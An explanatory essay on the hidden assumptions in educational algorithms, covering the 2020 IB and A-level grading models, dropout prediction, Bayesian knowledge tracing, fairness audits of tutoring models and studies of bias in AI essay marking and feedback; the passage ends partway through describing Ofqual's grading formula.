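# Assumptions inside educational algorithms, and whether human judgement can correct their unjust outcomes

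## What educational algorithms assume, and how an outcome can be unjust

An educational algorithm is a fixed procedure, usually run by a computer, that turns data about students into a mark, grade, prediction, placement or next exercise. Schools, universities and exam boards use these algorithms to handle many students quickly and by the same rules. Every educational algorithm contains assumptions about how students learn, write and perform, and those assumptions are false for some students. The result can then be wrong or unfair, and people disagree about how teachers and officials should respond.

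In July 2020, Isabel Castañeda, one of the top-ranking students at her public high school in Colorado, received her results from the International Baccalaureate (IB), an international school programme whose grades can earn American students college credit. She had failed several courses, including higher-level Spanish, her native language, according to Gulf Times' *Global exam grading algorithm under fire for suspected bias*. The data journalist Meredith Broussard reported in The New York Times (2020) that Castañeda had scored 5 out of 5 the year before in Advanced Placement (AP) Spanish, a separate American exam, after two years of A+ grades in class. "Everybody believed that I was going to score very high," Castañeda told Broussard. She lost credits she had counted on at Colorado State University and expected this to cost her thousands of dollars.

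Castañeda had sat no exam because the IB had cancelled its May 2020 papers during the pandemic. It worked out grades from three components instead, which it described in *Awarding May 2020 results further information*. Examiners marked each student's coursework, teachers predicted each student's grade, and the IB then applied a "school context" factor. This factor reflected how accurate the school's past predictions had been and whether its students had tended to do better or worse in exams than in coursework. Every student in the same school, subject and level got the same factor. This was an algorithm, because it was a fixed procedure that turned data into grades, although the IB denied that it was a "computer-based algorithm".

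A surprising grade is not necessarily wrong. The International Baccalaureate (IB) reports that in a normal year, 55% of students get a grade different from the one their teachers predicted. Castañeda's AP score is better evidence, since it came from an outside exam. The IB's description still leaves several explanations open, and the remedy depends on which is true. An examiner may have misjudged her coursework. The school factor may have pulled her grade down because of how other students had done, although their exam results say little about a native speaker's Spanish. Whatever grade she deserved, she may also have had a legitimate complaint about how the IB reached the grade it gave her.

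### From data to consequence

In *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, Kizilcec and Lee (2020) divide how an educational algorithm works into three steps, which are measurement, model learning and action. They illustrate these steps with college admissions, and later use dropout prediction to compare definitions of fairness. Dropout prediction is the easier example to follow because a student either drops out or stays.

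A school authority collects past students' grades, attendance and test scores (X), and records whether each student dropped out (Y = 1) or stayed (Y = 0). Programmers then fit a model, a formula f that captures the relationship between X and Y among those students as closely as possible. For a new student, the formula gives a score, f(X). A score of 0.3 means roughly that three in ten past students with records like hers dropped out. Somebody must also choose a threshold, t, and the school flags the student only if f(X) is greater than t. If her score is 0.3, she is flagged when t is 0.25 but not when it is 0.35. Being flagged may lead to a call home, a place in a support class or a teacher who now expects less of her.

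Wisconsin's public schools had a system of this kind. Twice a year they received a list of students labelled green, yellow or red, based on inputs that included race and whether a student qualified for free or reduced-price lunches (The Markup, *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). When the system predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, according to *Stitching Your Own Safety Net* (The Markup, 2023). The threshold explains a good deal of this error rate, though the model may also be partly broken. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) puts the threshold at a 78.5% predicted chance of graduating, so a student just below it still has, by the model's estimate, a better than 75% chance of graduating. Whoever set the threshold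 there accepted many false alarms in order to miss fewer students in trouble.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows from it. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026), a paper on predictive advising, warns that a risk label can change how staff treat a student, reduce the support she gets, and so cause the failure it predicted. The false alarm would then appear in the records as a correct prediction.

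Some educational algorithms are not fitted to data from past students. For example, a tutoring program may move a pupil on after a set number of correct answers in a row. That rule is a very crude student model, the part of a program that represents what a student knows or is likely to do.

Such systems now reach most stages of a student's career. According to Baker and Hawn's *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, they are already used at scale for predicting dropout, scoring essays, graduate admissions and estimating what a student knows. Tutoring programs choose exercises, and placement tools recommend courses. General-purpose chatbots can also mark essays. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which an early version of ChatGPT gave different marks depending on cues about the writer's race, income and school. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms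 in Decision-Making in Higher Education* (McConvey, Guha and Kuzminykh, 2023) reviews 62 papers that proposed algorithms for universities, for purposes from grade prediction to admissions. Twenty-eight used demographic data, and over time the proposals moved towards automated decisions and models that are harder to explain. Because these are researchers' designs, they show where the field was heading better than they show what any given university uses.

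### Where the assumptions sit

An embedded assumption is something the procedure treats as true of every student, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. A student is atypical if the assumption is false for her. The output is then unreliable for her, even if she is ordinary in other respects. There are four places to look for such assumptions.

One assumption lies in the choice of what to measure. Nobody can observe academic ability or quality of argument directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain that designers have to infer such qualities from things they can observe, using a measurement model that describes statistically how the two are related. The simplest model uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality of interest. For example, a model that uses income as a proxy for a person's social and economic position may set s = i,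 where s is the position and i the income, and also assume that income is measured without error. Both assumptions can be wrong. In admissions, a designer who uses college grades as the proxy for success at college assumes that other kinds of success do not count.

Educational algorithms also depend on assumptions about which students are comparable. The school factor in the IB's model was based on the assumption that the gap between Castañeda's coursework and her exam performance would resemble the gap among earlier students at her school. A badly chosen comparison group can harm more than a few outliers. Baker and Hawn cite work on software that detects students' emotions, in which detectors built from a mixture of urban, suburban and rural students performed worse for all three populations than detectors built for each separately.

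Designers also have to make assumptions about how students learn. A tutoring program that treats a run of correct answers as mastery assumes that a lucky or shaky run means the same as a secure one. *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Holstein and Doroudi, 2021) connects this problem with unequal results for slower learners.

Finally, educational algorithms make assumptions about how students normally behave. Holstein and Doroudi point out that many tutoring programs assume each student works alone, but students in some cultures tend to work through them together, so the program may credit one pupil with a group's answers. The same problem is more acute for students with disabilities. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) describes tools built for a "universal user", an unstated idea of the standard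 person. Students with disabilities do not fit that idea, even though no designer decided to exclude them.

### Accurate records, excluded students

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2025) argues that bias can enter when people choose the problem, collect the data, design the algorithm, build the model or put it to use. Stinson disagrees with Yann LeCun, who wrote in 2020, when he was chief AI scientist at Facebook, that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. LeCun's claim suggests that better data is the cure.

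Stinson's plainest example involves no machine learning. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, who were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late. The boards had falsely assumed that a pupil's place in the alphabet would not affect her schooling. As Stinson observes, they could not have fixed this by correcting the data, because the surnames were already correct.

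Whether sorting people is unjust depends as much on the task as on the sorting rule. Stinson once supervised a university maths exam where students were assigned to rooms alphabetically, and one room held about 80 students with Z surnames, all but one of them Asian. They had the same lighting, desks and paper as everyone else, so the sorting did not disadvantage them.

LeCun's remedy works for some faults. If an admissions model predicts badly for a small group because it was trained on few of that group's records, more records may help. If an essay-scoring program was trained on teachers' prejudiced marks, people can re-mark the essays. But more data of the same kind will not fix a rule that applies the wrong criterion to accurate records. To correct a result, people therefore have to know which fault produced it.

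### Measurement error, unfair standard, procedural wrong

An outcome can be unjust in three ways, and they call for different kinds of correction.

Measurement error is the simplest way an outcome can be unjust. The outcome is wrong by the procedure's own standard, such as a B for work that merits an A under the marking scheme. A second examiner using the same scheme can correct the error. The International Baccalaureate let schools ask examiners to re-mark coursework, which could help a student whose first examiner had missed a good argument. Tes' *IB ‘concession’ over grade appeals* reported that the IB at first said it would change a coursework mark only if it was off by at least three marks, but later agreed to correct errors of one or two.

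If a standard is unfair, the outcome is unjust to the student even when it is computed correctly. Suppose a university's admissions formula gives points for AP grades, and an applicant's school offers no AP classes, which Kizilcec and Lee note is a particular problem in low-income districts. If she asks for a review, the reviewer will find that she has no AP grades and confirm the score. The review can't help her as long as the reviewer must use the same formula, because the score was calculated correctly.

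*IB update on May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme results*, published that August, gives a similar example of a student with a predicted grade of 6, a coursework grade of 6 and a final grade of 5. A second examiner who confirmed the coursework grade would not have changed the final grade. After about 700 of 3,020 schools had asked for reviews, the IB helped such students by changing the rule. It made the coursework grade the final grade wherever the teachers' prediction was no more than one grade below it, and lowered nobody's result. It is debatable whether the original school factor was unjust. Grace Abuhamad, a policy adviser at the AI company Element AI, told the reporter on the Gulf Times story that a school factor could counteract schools that inflate their students' marks. That is a fair reason to have one, but it offers little to an honest student at a school with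 a poor record of prediction.

A procedural wrong lies in how a decision is made, whatever the result. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of a college that admits students by random number generator. The draw favours no group, but it is unfair because it is arbitrary and nobody can be held to account for it. Human Rights Watch made a similar complaint in *Algorithm Shouldn't Decide Students' Future* (2020), saying the IB had assigned grades without explanation or any meaningful way to seek redress. The claim about redress is too strong, since the IB had opened a review service in July, though students had to go through their schools to use it. Even a student who got the grade she deserved could object to the lack of an explanation.

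### Override, appeal and routing

People can intervene in an algorithm's decisions in several ways. In an override, a person replaces the algorithm's output with a different decision. For example, a teacher might see that a tutoring program has moved a pupil on too soon and send him back for more practice. An appeal is a request for a person to reconsider a result, and it may end in an override or in confirmation of the original result. Routing, which computer scientists call deferral, means sending selected cases to a person and leaving the rest to the algorithm.

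An appeal depends on a student or school noticing that something is wrong and having the time and confidence to say so. With routing, a rule fixed beforehand selects the cases for human review, and it can select the wrong ones. Kizilcec and Lee describe an admissions office that reads further only the applications with predicted success above a threshold. Applicants whom the model underrates most need a human reader, but they may fall below the threshold and never get one.

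There are four main positions on what human judgement should do about unjust outcomes:

- People should have the final say, because a teacher or examiner who knows the student can see what no general rule foresaw.
- Institutions should keep to consistent rules, because case-by-case judgement treats similar students differently and leaves room for favouritism.
- Institutions should change the system itself, because an override for one student leaves the same fault in place for the next.
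- Institutions should send people only some decisions, those in which human judgement is likely to improve on the algorithm's output.

Much of the disagreement is about accuracy, and evidence can help settle that part. Procedural wrongs raise the separate question of whether an institution owes a student a human decision even when a person would be no more accurate than the algorithm.

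## How tutoring and marking software misreads some students

Tutoring programs can misjudge what a student knows, and marking programs can misjudge what she has written. What a teacher or examiner could correct depends on the error. The tutoring case is easier to follow because one common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, is simple enough to work through by hand. Albert Corbett and John Anderson published it in 1995 as a way for a tutoring program to decide when a student has practised a skill enough to move on.

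### Four numbers for each skill

Bayesian knowledge tracing treats a skill, such as adding fractions, as something a student either knows or does not know. The program cannot observe which is true, so it keeps an estimate, L, of the probability that she knows the skill, and revises it after every answer. It needs four numbers to do this:

- the probability that she knows the skill before the first question (the starting value of L)
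- the probability that she learns it at any one question, if she did not know it before (T)
- the probability that she guesses the right answer without knowing the skill (G)
- the probability that she slips, giving a wrong answer although she knows the skill (S)

Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, give the update formulas in a form that also allows for forgetting. The standard version leaves forgetting out. After a right answer, the revised estimate is

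L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

The top line is the probability that she knows the skill and does not slip. The bottom line adds the other way of getting a right answer, which is to guess it. After a wrong answer, the revised estimate is

L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The program then allows for the chance that she learned the skill from the question itself:

next L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Once L passes a mastery threshold, usually 0.95, the program moves her on.

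Suppose the starting value is 0.3, T is 0.1, G is 0.2 and S is 0.1, and a student gets the first question right. The top line is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the bottom line is 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so L′ is 0.66. Adding the chance of learning gives 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.1, or about 0.69. The table continues the calculation for a student who gets everything right and for one who gets only the second question wrong.

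| After question | All answers right | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.98 (moves on) | 0.69 |
| 4 | | 0.92 |
| 5 | | 0.98 (moves on) |

One wrong answer takes the estimate back to where it started because the slip value, the chance that a student who knows the skill gets a question wrong, is only 10%. A student who does not know the skill gets a question wrong 80% of the time, so a wrong answer is strong evidence of not knowing it.

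These formulas assume that the same four numbers, which programmers fit to the answers of past students, apply to every student. They also assume that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and the standard version assumes that nobody forgets. Lee and colleagues point out that the formulas also treat all questions on the same skill as equally hard, and mastery of one skill as no evidence about any other.

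A shared slip value can by itself make the program misjudge a student. Suppose two students both know how to add fractions. One slips 10% of the time, as the program assumes. The other slips 40% of the time, perhaps because the wording of the questions is unclear to her or because a disability makes it hard to enter her answers. With the numbers above, a student can finish in three questions only by getting all three right. The first student has a probability of 0.9³, or about 0.73, of doing this, and the second has a probability of 0.6³, or about 0.22. The second student will pass eventually, but she needs eight or nine questions on average, while the first needs fewer than four. She spends the extra time practising something she already knows. She also appears to be struggling with fractions if her teacher relies on the program's estimates.

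These slip rates are invented, but there is evidence that wording and language affect how well students perform. Holstein and Doroudi cite research in which students' results on maths word problems varied with how familiar the situation was, although the underlying maths was the same. They also cite an experiment in which African American students showed more scientific reasoning when an on-screen tutor spoke African American Vernacular English than when it spoke mainstream American English. A program that records only right and wrong answers cannot distinguish a student who does not know the maths from one who was put off by the question.

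### Fast and slow learners

A shared learning rate causes a different problem, which Corbett and Anderson noticed when they introduced the method. Their model underestimated above-average students, who then did more exercises than they needed. It overestimated below-average students, who did too few exercises and scored worse on the test than the model predicted.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, turned this observation into a criticism about fairness. They call an outcome equitable when slow and fast learners reach the same level of knowledge, even if the slow learners take longer. To test whether knowledge tracing achieves this, they simulated students, so they knew for certain who had learned the skill.

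Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow learners, who had a 5% chance of learning a skill at each question, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance but were otherwise identical. They fitted one model to a mixed group of 200 students, which gave a learning rate of 9.6%, and then used it to teach 5,000 simulated students of each kind. Among the slow learners, 5.5% moved on without having learned the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast learners. The model's learning rate was nearly twice the slow learners' true rate, so its estimates of their knowledge reached the threshold for moving on too early.

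A threshold of 0.95 means accepting that roughly one student in 20 will move on unready, so 5.5% is close to what the designers accepted. The result looks unfair because nearly all of these errors fall on the slow learners. In *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education*, Eynon uses the term "aggregation bias" for errors that arise when one model is used for everyone.

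The simpler rule of counting right answers in a row has the same fault. When the rule required three, 10.3% of Doroudi and Brunskill's slow learners moved on without having learned the skill, compared with 0.9% of the fast ones. Requiring five cut these figures to 0.4% and 0.02%, but students who had learned the skill then did about ten unnecessary questions instead of about four.

Giving all students the same amount of practice would be much worse. To make the gap between slow and fast learners as small as it was under knowledge tracing, Doroudi and Brunskill would have had to give each student around 46 unnecessary questions on average. They criticise knowledge tracing for being less fair than it could be, but they do not recommend returning to uniform lessons. The size of the gap depends on the sixfold difference in learning rates they chose, so we cannot use the simulation to estimate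 how many real pupils move on too soon.

The assumption that knowledge is all or nothing did more damage. In a second simulation, students improved a little with every question, as someone might with essay planning or mental arithmetic. Knowledge tracing could fit their answers only with a slip value of 0.41, which meant treating half-trained students' errors as slips by students who knew the skill. It declared mastery when slow learners would get the next question right 49% of the time and fast learners 60%, levels that few teachers would call mastery.

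### Gaps between groups in newer models

Many commercial tutoring programs still use Bayesian knowledge tracing or a simple rule such as three correct answers in a row. Researchers have largely moved on to deep knowledge tracing, which uses neural networks. These models have no separate numbers for guessing or slipping. They learn patterns from millions of past answers to predict whether a student will get the next question right.

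*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) audited four such models, called DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT, using two datasets. One contains 15.9 million answers by 118,971 students on the maths platform Eedi. The other contains 166,875 assessment submissions by 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university.

Their measure of fairness builds on AUC, a common measure of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model predicted a higher chance of success on a randomly chosen question that a student got right than on a randomly chosen question that a student got wrong. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

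AUC is also the area under a curve. To draw the curve, choose a threshold above which a prediction counts as "will get it right". Then find the share of right answers that the model predicted correctly, and the share of wrong answers that it mistook for right ones. Each threshold gives one point, with the second share, x, along the bottom and the first up the side. Draw one curve for each of two groups of students, and the area between the curves is the measure that Dang and colleagues use, called ABROCA:

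ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |R₁(x) − R₂(x)| dx

R₁(x) and R₂(x) are the heights of the two curves at x. A value of 0 means the model separates right from wrong answers equally well for both groups at every threshold. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, an advantage at one threshold cannot cancel out a disadvantage at another.

On the Eedi data, all four models had an AUC 0.018 to 0.023 lower for pupils who qualified for free school meals or similar support than for other pupils. The gap between boys and girls was 0.004 or less. The Open University data showed almost the reverse, with a gap of 0.015 to 0.019 between men and women and no reliable gap between richer and poorer areas. A vendor who found no gender gap on one platform would therefore have little reason to expect the same on another.

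These average gaps are small, and Dang and colleagues do not claim that they harm students' learning, but the gaps in some individual skills are larger. Across AKT's predictions for 195 maths skills, the worst gap between poorer and richer pupils was 0.122, about five times the overall figure. Some large gaps will appear by chance when there are few answers per skill, but 39 of the 195 stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers treat 39 as an upper limit. A bad estimate in one topic matters to the pupils concerned even if the program works well in the others.

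AKT was also the most accurate model on the Eedi data, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.757 to 0.765 for the others, and it had the largest gap between disadvantaged pupils and the rest. Unlike the other models, it estimates how hard each question is. When Dang and colleagues removed that part, the extra accuracy and the extra gap both disappeared. They conclude that the improvement does some harm to disadvantaged pupils. That seems too harsh, since overall AUC rose by about four points and the poorer pupils' shortfall grew by only half a point. Poorer pupils almost certainly got better predictions, though they gained less than other pupils did.

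This kind of audit has limits that matter for atypical students. A lower AUC means the model is worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but it does not show whether the program holds pupils back or moves them on too soon. The audit can also compare only groups recorded in the data. It found no reliable gap for disabled students at the Open University, but the test data included only 327 of them, with about seven submissions each. "Disabled" also covers many different conditions, so an average could easily hide the problems of a student who slips 40% of the time because she cannot read the diagrams.

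The result can depend on which scores count as correct. Nearly all the Open University submissions met the official pass mark of 40, so Dang and colleagues counted only scores of 70 or more as correct. When they used 60, the gender gap was no longer significant. At 40 it returned, larger than at 70, along with a gap between students from richer and poorer areas.

Newer models also rely more on the assumption that future students will learn as past ones did. Lee and colleagues trained several models on data from one school year and tested them on later years, between 2019 and 2024. Over four years, the AUC of Bayesian knowledge tracing fell by about 0.03, while that of the most accurate neural network fell by about 0.17. Without retraining, a program that was the more accurate choice when a school bought it could become the less accurate one.

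### Marking essays

A tutoring program usually has an answer key, but there is none for essays, and two experienced examiners can reasonably disagree about what mark an essay deserves. Large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now mark essays given only a description of the task and a marking scheme.

OpRaise, a research project led from the University of Cambridge, tested how well AI models mark university essays. For *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, 125 psychology students at three English universities volunteered 761 essays that human examiners had already marked. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them again. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a sample of the essays, kept the best version for each model and combined the three models' marks into one mark for each essay.

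British universities mark essays out of 100 and sort the marks into five bands: first, upper second, lower second, third and fail. The table shows how often the combined AI mark fell in the same band as the human mark, and how far apart the two marks were on average. The last column is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily, with 1 being perfect agreement.

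| University | Essays | Same band | Average difference in marks | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that the AI's accuracy differed between universities because the range of marks did. Cambridge marks covered the narrowest range and Manchester Metropolitan marks the widest. If most students get an upper second, a marker who gives nearly everyone an upper second will usually be right. The range of marks is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cambridge also comes out best on the score that corrects for chance. The type of assignment may matter too, since the Cambridge essays all came from supervised exams and the Manchester Metropolitan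 ones from coursework.

All three models pulled marks toward the middle. On average, essays that human examiners had marked at 75 got several points less from the models, and essays marked at 50 got several points more. Human and AI marks agreed best in the high 50s and low 60s. Suppose a program moves every mark 40% of the way toward 60. An essay worth 62 gets 61 and stays an upper second, but an essay worth 75 gets 69 and misses a first, which begins at 70. A failing essay worth 35 gets 45 and passes, so the student may miss help that they need.

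Part of this pattern would appear with any second marker. Human marks depend partly on luck, and the essays with the very highest marks are more likely than others to have had good luck, so a second examiner would probably give them slightly lower marks on average. But a second examiner would normally spread the marks about as widely as the first, whereas the spread of the models' marks was between 47% and 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and university. This narrower spread is better evidence of a fault in the models than the lower marks for the best essays.

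Style also affected the models' marks more than the examiners'. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences or more linking words. These effects were small, with vocabulary the strongest, but the same features had almost no relationship with the examiners' marks. The models used length and vocabulary as proxies for quality without being instructed to.

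An examiner may see that a student's original argument, made in four short pages of plain sentences, is better than anything in the textbook. A program that leans toward middling marks and favours long, elaborate prose can mark her down for both reasons. This is an inference from OpRaise's two findings, because the project did not test unconventional essays separately. Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, draws a similar conclusion when she warns that reliance on these models "underestimates brilliance".

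OpRaise treated the human marks as correct, though it acknowledges that they measure an essay's quality imperfectly. The universities had checked the marks through their usual procedures, but experienced examiners often agree only moderately about essays. At Cambridge, the models agreed with the examiners about as well as a second examiner would be expected to. A disagreement between a model and an examiner about one essay does not, on its own, show which of them is wrong. The systematic patterns are harder to dismiss, because random differences between examiners would not make the models favour long essays.

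Getting a mark from a second model doesn't help much either, because the three models' marks agreed with one another much more closely than with the examiners' marks. When the researchers repeated the test, two of the models gave the same essay an identical mark at least 98% of the time. A student who asked for the program to mark her essay again would nearly always get the same result, whether or not it was right. OpRaise recommends that a person always decide the final mark, with AI marks used to pick out essays that need a second look. Texas already has people rescore some of the state test answers that software has marked. Some students in OpRaise's focus groups also said they would feel cheated if no person had read their work.

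The study covers one subject, and its students were volunteers. OpRaise states that its figures apply only to the models it tested, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models by June 2026. A university that wants to use any of these models would have to test it on its own students' essays.

### When the program knows who the writer is

Bayesian knowledge tracing makes errors because it ignores differences between students. Language models can make the opposite error of treating an irrelevant fact about a student as relevant.

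In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) told four language models to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. Half the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers then repeated the request with the same essays, adding one sentence about the writer, for example that she was Black, was unmotivated or had a learning disability.

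When the researchers described the writer as an English language learner, the models' comments used words such as "spelling", "verb" and "apostrophe" more often, and words such as "evidence", "argument" and "counterargument" less often. One comment for such a writer read, "The correct spelling is 'technology'." Without the label, a typical comment was "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." Writers presented as Black got more praise, more references to their personal experience and less advice about evidence than writers presented as white. Girls got more comments expressing love for their work, and boys got more comments about reasoning.

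To measure the change, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words that most distinguished each kind of feedback. Excluding very common words and words about the essay topic, words from the English-learner list made up 4.9% of the feedback when the models had no information about the writer and 8.7% when the writer was labelled an English learner. For the list associated with Black students, the share rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some rise was certain because the researchers had chosen words that were more common in that feedback. The size of the rise is therefore more informative than the fact that it occurred, though less informative than the comments themselves.

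The software gave English language learners less advice about their arguments than it gave other students, although the arguments were the same. A teacher might reasonably give these learners more help with verbs, but if feedback of this kind continued all year, they would practise apostrophes while other pupils practised answering objections. Tan and colleagues did not test whether pupils learned less from it. They cite research that human teachers also tend to overpraise minority students and hold back criticism, so having teachers write the comments would not automatically solve the problem.

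The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which are now old. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing*, notes that schools' writing tools are commonly built on them, but that the study left out the newest models. The newest models may do better or worse. The researchers also told the models the pupils' race or disability outright, which a teacher might never do. When they gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

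### Individual models and erased differences

Engineers can respond to findings like these in two main ways, by fitting the model to each student or by removing differences between groups from the model.

Fitting the model to each student avoids the assumption that everyone is alike. When Doroudi and Brunskill gave their slow and fast learners separate models with the correct learning rates, 3% of slow learners and 2% of fast learners moved on without the skill. The gap between the two groups had been more than five percentage points. A real program does not know a student's learning rate in advance, so it has to estimate the rate as she works. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla designed a model that does this, and report that it led to more effective and more equitable teaching plans than the classical version (*Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, 2022).

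The correct slip value both helps and hinders the student who slips 40% of the time. With S at 0.4 and the other numbers as before, a wrong second answer lowers her estimate only to 0.49 instead of 0.30. But a right answer is now weaker evidence that she knows the skill, so three in a row take her only to 0.946, just short of the threshold, and she needs a fourth. The program also has to detect that she slips often, which is difficult because after a handful of questions her record looks much like that of a student who is still learning. Since unclear questions cause her slips, clearer questions would help her more than a more accurate slip value.

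Fitting a model to each student also cannot correct a wrong assumption about how learning works. Corbett and Anderson adjusted their model for each student and got better predictions of test scores. In later experiments, weaker students still did worse on the test, although the model predicted that nearly everyone had mastered the material. Doroudi and Brunskill's results for gradual learners suggest why. When they fitted separate all-or-nothing models to slow and fast learners, the program declared mastery when slow learners were getting 45% of answers right and fast learners 56%, slightly worse than with one shared model.

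The other reply is to remove group differences. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, survey many methods for this. Some split the estimate of a student's ability into a part related to her group and a part unrelated to it, and keep only the unrelated part. Others change how the model learns. Dang and colleagues tried two of this second kind. One gives more weight during training to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than expected. The other trains a second network to predict a student's group from the first network's internal data, and adjusts the first network until the second can no longer predict the group. Neither method narrowed the gaps noticeably, except in one case where the model's AUC also fell from 0.839 to 0.711. For topics where a gap persists, Dang and colleagues suggest that people review the program's decisions about mastery.

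Even when removal works, it may be a mistake. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, worked out what it costs to make a model predict the same average result for two groups. They measure the cost in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model cannot use a student's group directly, the smallest possible increase in error is

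p₀p₁Δ² / R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the students, and Δ is the gap in average results that the best model predicts. R² measures how well a student's record predicts her group, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. With two groups of equal size, a gap of 10 percentage points and an R² of 0.1, the added error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.025. A lower R² increases the added error because, when the record is a poor guide to a student's group, the correction has to change individual predictions a great deal to close the average gap.

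In a knowledge-tracing network trained on real data, Hounzinhin and colleagues found that removing the gap raised the Brier score by 0.021 on average. Although this increase is small beside the 0.25 that a model would score by always predicting 50%, the added errors run in opposite directions for the two groups. Suppose one group gets 50% of questions right and the other 60%, and the corrected model predicts 55% for both. It now overestimates the students who are behind and underestimates those who are ahead. If the tutor offers a hint whenever the predicted chance of success is below 52%, the students who are behind stop getting hints. They also get exercises that are too hard, and the program ends their practice too early. Doroudi and Brunskill's slow learners suffered the same harm, but here a fairness correction causes it.

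Hounzinhin and colleagues argue that a tutoring program should accurately predict a real gap between groups, and that fairness should determine who gets help. In their simulated tutor, giving extra help to the group that was behind worked as well as their more complicated methods. They have not tested this with real students. They also assume that the recorded gap reflects what students know. If one group scores lower because the questions are badly worded for it, even an accurate prediction of its scores will be a poor estimate of its knowledge.

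The argument does not justify the feedback that Tan and colleagues studied. The model already had the essay, so leaving out the writer's race loses no useful information about her arguments. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she avoids giving it background on particular students. She gives it her marking criteria and a specific goal, such as getting a pupil who usually writes one to three sentences to write four or five.

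## England's 2020 exam grades and the students the model could not fit

Tutoring programs and marking software work from a student's own answers, but in summer 2020 England's exam boards had to grade students who had sat no exams. They calculated most A-level grades from how earlier students at the same school had done. A levels are subject exams that students usually take at 18, and universities choose applicants largely on the results. Such a model is likely to grade a student wrongly if her school has rarely taught anyone like her. Ofqual, the exams regulator, knew this and tried to find such students before the results came out.

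The education secretary cancelled the exams on 18 March because of the coronavirus pandemic. Ofqual then asked every school and college to submit a centre assessment grade for each student in each subject, which was the grade the student would most likely have achieved if exams had gone ahead. It also asked them to rank their students in each subject, because teachers tend to be better at comparing students than at predicting their grades. Two members of staff had to sign off each set of judgements, which schools were not allowed to discuss with students or parents.

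On 31 March the education secretary directed Ofqual to standardise grades across schools and to keep the national spread of grades similar to previous years. The centre assessment grades were much higher than that. According to Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), 13.9% of them were A*, the top grade, compared with 7.7% of A-level results in 2019, and 37.7% were A or above, compared with 25.2%. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. Some students have a bad day every year, so predictions that were reasonable for each student were too high in total. Ofqual also feared that some schools had been more generous than others, which would penalise students at the stricter ones.

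Ofqual decided to predict a set of A-level grades for each school and use the school's ranking of its students to determine who got which. It rejected the option of predicting each student's grade from her own results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, because the correlation between GCSE and A-level results is only 0.57 to 0.71. GCSEs therefore account for between a third and a half of the variation in A-level grades.

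### From a school's past to a student's grade

For each school and subject, the model started from the A-level results of 2017 to 2019. It then adjusted them if this year's students had better or worse GCSE results than the earlier ones. The formula was

P = c + r(q − p)

The exam boards applied it to each grade in turn. For A*, the letters mean:

- c: the share of the school's past students who got an A*
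- p: the share of those past students who would have got an A* if they had done as well as students nationally with similar GCSE results
- q: the same national prediction for this year's students
- r: the share of students whose GCSE results the exam boards could find, using the past or the current figure, whichever was lower
- P: the share of this year's students the model predicted would get an A*

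For the other grades, each share covers students with that grade or better.

To find p and q, the boards split A-level students nationally into ten equal groups by average GCSE result and worked out how often each group got each grade. In the subject Ofqual used as an illustration, 36.1% of the top group got an A*, 9.2% of the next group and 2.8% of the one after. The boards then averaged these percentages across the students at a school.

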